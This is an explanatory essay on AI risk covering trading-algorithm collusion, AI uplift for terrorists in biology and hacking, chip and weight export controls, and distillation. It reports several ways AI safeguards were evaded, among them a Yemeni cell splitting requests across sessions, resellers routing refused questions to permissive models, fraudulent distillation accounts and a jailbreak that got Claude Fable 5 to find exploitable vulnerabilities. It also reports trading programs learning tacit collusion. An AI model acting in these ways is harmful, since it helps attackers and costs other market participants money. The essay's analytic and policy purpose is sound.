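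### Keeping prices favourable without an agreement

Trading programs might also learn to stop competing with each other. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests this in a simulated market.

In each round, several informed traders, all programs that learn by trial and error, receive an asset's true value. They trade alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but not to information about the asset's value. A market maker sets the price. The programs can't communicate, nobody tells them to cooperate, and their memory holds only the previous round's price and asset value.

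A simplified example shows the possible gain. Two traders know a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Price rise | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3,333 | $6.67 | $11,100 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | $5.00 | $12,500 |

Both earn more by holding back, which leaves the price further from the share's real value and hurts everyone else. But each has an incentive to cheat, because it makes about $14,100 if it buys 3,750 shares while the other holds back.

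Dou and colleagues found two ways in which programs can end up holding back anyway.

When there is little random trading and prices are slow to reflect real values, the programs learn to punish cheating. A program that buys too much moves the price further than expected, and the others respond by trading aggressively. In the example, a cheater gains about $1,600 once and then loses about $1,400 in each round of punishment, so two rounds make cheating unprofitable.

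When there is a lot of random trading, the programs can't tell cheating from noise, so punishment doesn't work. They hold back for a sillier reason. The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. Leaving out the value of future rounds, the rule is:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest profit

The parameter a sets how quickly the program discounts past results. Suppose it rates a bold order at 12 and a cautious one at 11, and the bold order loses 20 in an unlucky round. If a is 0.1, the estimate for the bold order falls to 8.8. The program switches to the cautious order and rarely tries the bold one again, so it never corrects the estimate. If a were 0.01, the estimate would fall only to about 11.7, and the program would keep placing the bold order. Good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect, because the program keeps using the action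 that went well, and its estimate drifts back to normal.

Bold orders have more variable results, so the trading programs are more likely to abandon them. The programs all become too cautious, and together they earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

Less random trading makes the punishment strategy work better but weakens the learning mistake, so the same reform could help in one market and do harm in another.

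Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), arguing that people can't have a secret agreement without an agreement. He has a point about the word, but other investors lose the same money whatever anyone calls it. The problem is also harder for regulators, because competition law usually looks for an agreement or at least some communication, and here there is neither.

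A better reason for doubt is that this happened only in a simulation, which Dou and colleagues describe as a proof of concept. Their programs are very simple, and all of them use the same algorithm with the same settings. This makes collusion easier, though they say collusion doesn't strictly require it. They also think traders would avoid adopting better algorithms, since that could start a contest that destroyed everyone's profits, but real trading firms are spending billions of dollars on that contest. The simulations give regulators a good reason to look for this behaviour in real markets, but they don't show that it is common there.

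### Cyberattacks and the job of supervisors

Financial stability officials are currently more worried about hacking than about trading programs. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that he told firms to prepare for attacks or failures that hit many of them at once. In the same letter, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), he also warned of a disorderly fall in markets.

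AI helps banks here as well, and some Wall Street firms had early access to Mythos Preview. The US Treasury is taking part in a government clearinghouse for sharing information about such flaws (Business Standard). Smaller banks without that access may run the same software with fewer people to fix it.

Finance also has a long-established system of supervision, which AI mostly lacks. Bank supervisors can inspect confidential records without publishing them, test whether a bank would survive a crisis and make it hold enough capital to absorb losses. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast.

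In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed an international board for AI modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Jay Clayton, a former financial regulator, has so far preferred to rely on existing law.

Confidential inspection is the part of bank supervision most worth copying for AI. AI companies often say that they can't reveal more without helping their rivals. Banks could say the same, but supervisors see the banks' books anyway. Capital requirements would work less well for AI, because a reserve can cover a bank's financial losses but can't undo a pandemic. Supervisors would also need to understand what they were inspecting, and would have to hire from the same small group of people that AI companies and trading firms already pay so well.

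## How much does advanced AI help terrorists?

Terrorist groups can't compete for AI specialists or train a frontier model of their own, so the risk depends on how much models built by others add to the tools these groups already have, which researchers call uplift. Uplift varies widely between making propaganda, growing a virus and breaking into a company's network.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological weapons

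Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that carried out the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but there is no record of these making anyone ill. Few terrorist groups can match its resources, which included its own laboratories, thousands of followers and, by some estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. A former graduate student in virology ran its biological work.

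*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by Richard Danzig and colleagues for the think tank Center for a New American Security, draws on interviews with imprisoned members of the cult of that name. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but none of them is known to have caught anthrax. The cult had used a strain meant for vaccinating animals. During an earlier attempt to make botulinum toxin, a member fell into a fermentation tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

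Some people who worry about AI think the cult mainly lacked information. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote in 2023 that the botulinum project failed because the cult didn't understand the bacterium, and that AI could quickly fill such gaps in knowledge.

Others think it mainly lacked skill. Danzig and colleagues stress tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't easily write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about governments in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Even the Soviet Union, with thousands of scientists, had trouble getting written procedures to work in a new place, and secrecy made it harder for the scientists to learn from each other.

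The cult seems to have made both kinds of mistake, so its history doesn't settle whether information or skill is the main obstacle. If it is information, a good chatbot removes much of the obstacle, but if it is skill, the chatbot has to teach hands-on work that it can't see. AI could also reduce the number of experts a plot needs, leaving fewer people who might go to the police.

### What terrorists have done with AI so far

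Most documented use of AI by terrorists is for propaganda. In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks extremists online, said it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist sources. It also found a guide by Islamic State supporters to using AI tools securely, and a supporter who claimed to have used AI to transcribe the group's Arabic propaganda. After Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, its supporters circulated news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters. Europol's 2025 report on terrorism in the European Union also describes extremists using generative AI for propaganda.

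AI makes recruitment material cheaper to produce and easier to translate, but nobody has shown that it brings in more recruits. Islamic State attracted tens of thousands of foreign fighters in the 2010s without AI.

Court and police records contain a few cases of lone attackers using chatbots:

- On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged him. The chatbot gave him approval, which he apparently wanted, and no technical help that mattered.
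- In January 2025 an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already on the internet. The FBI treated the case as a suicide, so it may not count as terrorism at all.
- In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to the federal complaint against his alleged accomplice, the bomber had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Prosecutors accused the accomplice of supplying the chemicals, which no chatbot could have done.

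People built bombs long before chatbots existed, and there is no public evidence that either bomber would have failed without one. AI seems to have saved them some time at most.

AI did the most skilled work in a case involving a much stronger organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers on three missile and rocket programmes. The cell ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first one's work. Safeguards blocked many requests, but others got through, partly because the cell hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours members of the cell asked Claude why.

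Anthropic didn't name the group, but Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context makes clear it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. The Houthis control territory and already had missiles and people who understood them. Claude added to their programming capacity, which is real uplift, but it would have been much less useful to a group without missiles. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service, though it had built simulation tools that would keep running after the company banned its accounts.

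These cases differ from tests in which researchers pose as terrorists. In a 2024 study published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, researchers put extremist requests to several chatbots and got relevant answers about half the time. This shows that the chatbots' safeguards were weak, but not that terrorists were making such requests or that the answers would have worked.

The public record of how terrorists use AI is bound to be incomplete. Investigators learn about chatbot use when they seize a phone or when a company searches its logs, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no logs with any company.

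### Novices in a laboratory

No terrorist is publicly known to have used AI to make a biological weapon, so researchers have to use experiments to measure how much AI would help. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026). But someone who gets a correct answer from a model still has to do the lab work.

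Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other had the internet without AI. For eight weeks, both groups worked on safe tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

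Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

This is the best evidence that AI helps novices little, but it doesn't prove that AI doesn't help them at all. With only nine successes, the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in the chance of success to a 2.6-fold rise. The AI group also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it couldn't rule out no effect.

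The models often recommended the wrong materials. The group with AI and the group without it both said YouTube had helped them most. As the weeks passed, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

It's hard to say whether the result overstates or understates how much AI would help terrorists. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to build or get into without arousing suspicion. But a terrorist could spend years on the problem, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and would now have much better models than those of mid-2025.

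### Novices at a computer

AI helps far more when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Answers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI, and the true figure probably lies between 2.6 and 6.9.

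The novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also tried. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI, so this is weaker evidence about the value of expertise than it seems. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

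Planning an attack is also work on a screen, but it is much less like an exam. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the largest study of such planning, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They had 527 people with little scientific training write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only a search engine, another used an unreleased model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

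Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The model had to improve at least one score by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. It met this standard only for radiological attacks. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and it no longer met the standard when tested again. There was no material uplift in biology, although the specialists judged the instruction in 19% of the AI-assisted plans to be as good as an expert's.

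Under this rule, a model would have passed as safe if it greatly helped people starting from nothing but did little for people who already had a plan, even though a terrorist needs only one kind of help. The graders also had to guess whether each plan would work, because nobody could ethically test one.

A third study compared two models with each other, which is closer to the decision a developer faces when a similar model is already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, run before Beam's release, of whether Beam gave novices more help with a biological weapons plan than Kimi K3 did. The difference was not statistically significant, and the developers concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift. But a very small trial can easily miss a real effect, so a safer conclusion would have been only that they found no material uplift.

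### People who already know some biology

Novices may be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that people with university training may gain more from a model than beginners do, because they can ask better questions and notice more of its mistakes. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists would have been in this trained group.

In April 2026 Anthropic tested people with much more training. It gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The twelve people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the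 internet. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic adds that even experts would find a perfect procedure difficult to carry out.

Two months later the company tested Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each made up of a biologist, someone who knew how to plan operations and someone very good at using AI. All five produced plans for a catastrophic attack, but every plan had critical gaps.

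A more worrying result came from a harmless exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one AI specialist designed ways to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease expert beat all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours. Six pairs is a tiny sample, and all of them had AI, so the exercise can't measure how much AI helped. Still, it suggests that a good general biologist with AI can now make up for a missing specialist, at least at the design stage. Anthropic judged the risk of the model helping to create new chemical or biological weapons to be "low, but higher than for any previous model".

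Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and it has commercial reasons both to find them safe and to make them sound powerful. But the results mostly agree with those of independent tests. AI is now very good at the written part of biology, but there is much less evidence that it helps people complete the practical part. The most informative experiment would be to test experienced biologists in a laboratory with the newest models, but no such trial has been published.

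### Why developers didn't wait for proof

The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so before any study had shown dangerous uplift. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with new safeguards to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and called adding them a "precautionary decision".

One reason for acting early is that trials are bad at detecting changes in rare events. Suppose a model raises a terrorist group's chance of making a working weapon from one in a thousand to three in a thousand. The danger has tripled, but a trial with 100 people using the model and 100 without it would most likely produce no successes in either group, and the researchers would report no effect. A company that waits for proof may therefore not get it until there is an attack.

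Blocking too much also does harm. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it couldn't reliably tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones. It offered the biological abilities of Mythos 5 only to approved users. Almost everyone who asks a biology question is harmless, so nearly all the people blocked were students, doctors and researchers. That is a serious drawback when no one has measured the danger, but the restriction is much easier to reverse than a pandemic.

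The company's reasons for filtering have also changed. Its earlier filters were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. To explain the stricter filters on Fable 5, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. A government has the laboratories and trained staff that Aum Shinrikyo struggled to put together, so it can make better use of a model's advice.

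### The research Anthropic blocked

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published such evidence before. None of the cases involved a known terrorist group. Several of the scientists were doing state-backed research, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm.

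1. A grant application proposed making the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants presented it as civilian research but meant to do it at a military institute. Claude's filter blocked the requests.
2. A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models kept this person to Anthropic's weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help.
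3. Someone used Claude Opus 5 to write a whole grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filter allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
4. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. The filter mostly let them, since Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons.

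"Blocked" is therefore a good description of the first case but not of the last three. Anthropic eventually banned accounts in those cases, but only after much of the work was done, and often for using Claude from countries where it isn't available.

Bans didn't always last, either. The platform behind the chikungunya request served dozens of researchers through hidden routes. Its operators returned within days of the ban and changed the service so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

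Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, told Volz that these were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes further than the evidence Anthropic published. The same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the company said it couldn't tell which these scientists wanted. It also checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

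A small terrorist group could buy access from the same kind of reseller as the people in this account, and would look like any other customer with an odd email address. But it would still have no high-security laboratory and no colleagues who had worked with live viruses, while at least some of the scientists in Anthropic's cases had both.

### Breaking into a network for $168

Hacking requires no laboratory because the whole attack happens on computers, where AI is strongest. A model can do the work itself instead of explaining it to a beginner.

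Terrorist groups have usually depended on finding someone with the right skills. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, stole the personal details of about 1,300 American military and government employees and gave them to Islamic State, which published them as a list of people to kill. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Islamic State's other hacking was mostly defacing websites and taking over social media accounts.

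On 1 December 2026 AISI published a measure of how easy hacking skill has become to obtain. Its test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing secret commercial research. Specialists spent five months building and securing it, without deliberately leaving a way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

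*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. That is a drop in cost of about 60%. As recently as April, the best model AISI had tested, Mythos Preview, solved an easier network in only three of ten attempts.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but nobody was there to notice an alarm and respond. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first, though they had no passwords. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

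Other conditions made the result an underestimate. Help Net Security notes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had already taken the same precautionary approach to hacking that Anthropic took to biology. It said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level that includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without human help.

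A small group with $10,000 could pay for about 60 runs at the median price. Money is no longer much of an obstacle, and neither is finding a hacker like Ferizi, if the group can get a model to cooperate. But it would still have to defeat the safeguards on a closed model, gain initial access to a real network, and evade any defenders monitoring it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker with any of these steps.

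Criminals give some idea of what small groups can already do with AI. Anthropic's September report describes individual operators, including a politically motivated hacker using stolen access to AI, who each ran campaigns against many victims. The company believes that a year earlier this would have taken a team of skilled people. The operators attacked real organisations using models weaker than the ones AISI tested.

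But stealing data is easier than causing the kind of damage a terrorist usually wants. An attacker who controls a power company's office computers can't necessarily turn off the power, because the equipment that runs a plant is often on a separate network and has its own safety systems. AISI's test included no such equipment, and there is no public case of a terrorist group using AI to cause physical destruction through hacking.

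The safeguards may not remain an obstacle for long. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* cites a British official estimate that open-weight models with comparable hacking skills may appear in 2027. Once they do, a small group could run the attack on rented chips, and its main remaining obstacle would be its target's defences. It would presumably choose an organisation with weak ones.

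## Can access to a dual-use model be restricted?

A small water company's time to improve its defences depends partly on how long governments and developers can keep powerful models away from attackers. They can try to control the chips that train and run a model, its weights, the research behind it, the people who know how to build it, and the use of the finished model. Each of these controls places some burden on honest users, and none keeps out every attacker.

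### Uranium and encryption

Nuclear material is the encouraging precedent for restricting access. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium could be enough for a bomb. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and separating it takes a plant full of centrifuges. The material can't be copied, and inspectors can detect its radiation, weigh it, seal it and weigh it again a year later.

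Nuclear knowledge was harder to contain. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from his job in the Netherlands, and his network later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a country with the designs still needed years of work and a lot of equipment to build a bomb, and Libya never got one.

Encryption software is a discouraging precedent for restricting dual-use models. For much of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so Netscape sold Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys but exported a version with 40-bit keys. Longer keys take more guesses to break, and a 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using spare computing power at his institutions.

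By then strong encryption was already available abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the program's code in books, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the working software.

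A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. U.S. export controls were therefore costing American companies sales while foreign buyers could get encryption elsewhere. Online shopping also needed strong encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption code violated free speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but before it did, the government changed the rules in January 2000 to let companies export most strong encryption after a technical review. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak encryption made for export under the old rules.

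AI chips are physical goods, so access to them can be restricted much as access to uranium is. Model weights are harder to control because, like encryption software, they are easily copied. But a good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. A developer that keeps its weights closed therefore has a real chance of keeping the capability scarce for a while. Once it publishes them, it cannot recall the copies, just as Phil Zimmermann could not recall his encryption program PGP after its release in 1991.

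### Chips

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022, but the rules keep changing. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* gives the main steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | The limits expand to chips designed to fall just below them, and to Chinese companies' foreign branches |
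| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licensing system |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce that system, so Chinese companies can keep renting chips in other countries |
| December 2025 | Trump allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, a good chip but not its best, under licence |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies |

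The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at roughly 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about 32 years to finish a training run that 100,000 H100s could do in 90 days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit covers linked data centres together, so companies can't avoid it by splitting the chips between sites that work as one network.

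Chip controls can slow down large developers and the governments behind them, but they do almost nothing to stop a terrorist group that has downloaded an open model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the group can rent what it needs from an ordinary cloud company.

The controls also affect honest customers. The November rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials think smugglers use these countries. A Brazilian university may have to wait for US government approval that an American-owned company nearby does not need. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, many of them for Chinese customers. Existing operators have until February 2027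 to get a licence or drop those customers.

Smuggling is the obvious way around restrictions on chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Mint describes a case in which a US officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on Nvidia servers. According to the indictment, the staff showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones.

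Eight such officers covered the whole world in 2025, but there should be 20 by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later. Nvidia will also require some foreign cloud companies to use software that verifies where their chips are, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). The software already monitors more than 100,000 processors, which is a useful start but probably far fewer than smugglers have moved.

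Some ways around the chip restrictions are legal. ChinaTalk notes that the November rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. The rule also exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok, even though the same chips can train a language model.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals.

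Politics could weaken enforcement of chip export controls before any court does. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over his ties to a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for sending chips to China. He returned to the job 11 days later with Trump's help. After saying for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed it was happening, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026).

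### How much the chip controls have slowed China

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but finds that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such an advantage in computing power for training should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese developers close about half of that gap by training their models on American models' answers.

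The export controls explain at most part of the 13 months, because American companies spend far more and would have more chips anyway. Heffernan gives 2026 spending forecasts of about $764 billion for the largest American technology companies and $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Nobody can observe what China would have bought without the controls.

The November rule is a better test because it cuts off something Chinese developers were already using. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the power in clusters big enough to train the most advanced models. Each tenth of this rented power that the rule stops would put China's computing power a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress expects the rule to cut remote access roughly in half, which would set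 China's computing power back five or six months. The delay in its models would probably be shorter.

There are early signs that the rule is hurting Chinese AI developers. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the company would train its models more slowly and update them later. Tencent and Alibaba have stockpiles of chips and income from other businesses. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai have to keep releasing models to attract investors, so a long shortage could ruin them.

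Huang and others argue that the controls only encourage China to make its own chips. China is trying to do so, and the bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, without foreign memory chips, Huawei might produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Both forecasts could be right, since China could make most of the AI chips it uses and still have few of them.

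The argument also assumes that China would stay dependent if America kept selling. Reuters reports that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, which makes that dependence hard to maintain.

Eventually, China's own chip factories will matter more than American export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, would double America's advantage over China in computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the advantage could be between 5 and 17 times, depending on how quickly China expands chip production. Chip controls therefore look more useful for gaining a year or two than for gaining a decade.

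### Stealing the weights

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A one-gigabit office connection could send it out in a little over two hours.

Developers can encrypt the weights, limit who may handle them, watch for unusual access and restrict how fast data can leave the servers. If a company cut that connection to a hundredth of its speed, the same theft would take more than nine days, giving its security staff longer to notice. These measures also slow down the company's own engineers. A popular model has to run on thousands of machines, often in other companies' data centres, so there are many copies to protect.

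People can get hold of a model's weights without breaking into the developer's systems. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Staged release works much better when the chosen users run the model on the developer's servers than when they get a copy.

Export law adds little protection. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the first US controls on exporting the weights of advanced closed models, which were part of the January 2025 licensing system. The Trump administration didn't enforce them and, according to Morrison Foerster, formally removed them in November 2026. The controls wouldn't have stopped spies, who don't apply for licences, but they might have stopped a company from moving its weights to a badly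 guarded data centre abroad.

### Papers and people

US export rules generally don't cover published research, so developers mostly restrict access to their research by not publishing it. This makes it harder for outside scientists to check a company's claims or build on its work. Secrecy also doesn't work very well, because the important ideas can be short. Amodei said in 2025 that some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and took up only a few lines of code. An employee can remember that much, and California, where most of the big developers are based, doesn't let companies stop staff from joining a competitor.

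Companies can investigate new employees and divide up projects so that few people know everything. The simplest precaution, refusing to hire people from rival countries, would deprive companies of many top researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours. Many of them work for American companies, and those America turned away could work for its rivals.

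In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. Ding had pasted the information into a note-taking app on his work laptop and uploaded it to a personal account, which Google's defences against foreign hackers did little to prevent.

### Learning from a model's answers

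A rival can learn a great deal from a model without stealing anything from the developer's servers. To distil a model, the rival might send it a million programming problems, keep the answers that work, and train its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers forbid competitors to distil theirs.

Distillation still requires a decent starting model and chips to train it, and that model learns mainly the skills the developer asked the original model about. But the developer avoids much of the expensive trial and error that produced those skills.

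Misuse through fraudulent accounts is hard to stop because each request looks normal. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. A company can detect the pattern only by noticing that many accounts share payment details or internet addresses, or send unusually similar questions. It can also ask for identity documents, but innocent customers then have to provide them too. Hiding the model's reasoning is another option, though researchers would see less of how the model reached its answer.

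In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" theft of know-how from American AI companies, according to The Spectator Australia's *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026). China's embassy called accusations against the developer Moonshot AI entirely unfounded. Most of the public evidence comes from American companies that compete with the accused, but those companies do have the logs. Such theft would also help to explain how Chinese developers do so well with so few chips.

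### Three weeks without Fable 5

The most drastic attempt to control the use of a running model came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

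Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on 11 June. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but couldn't find out what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned this suspicion to the company.

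On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

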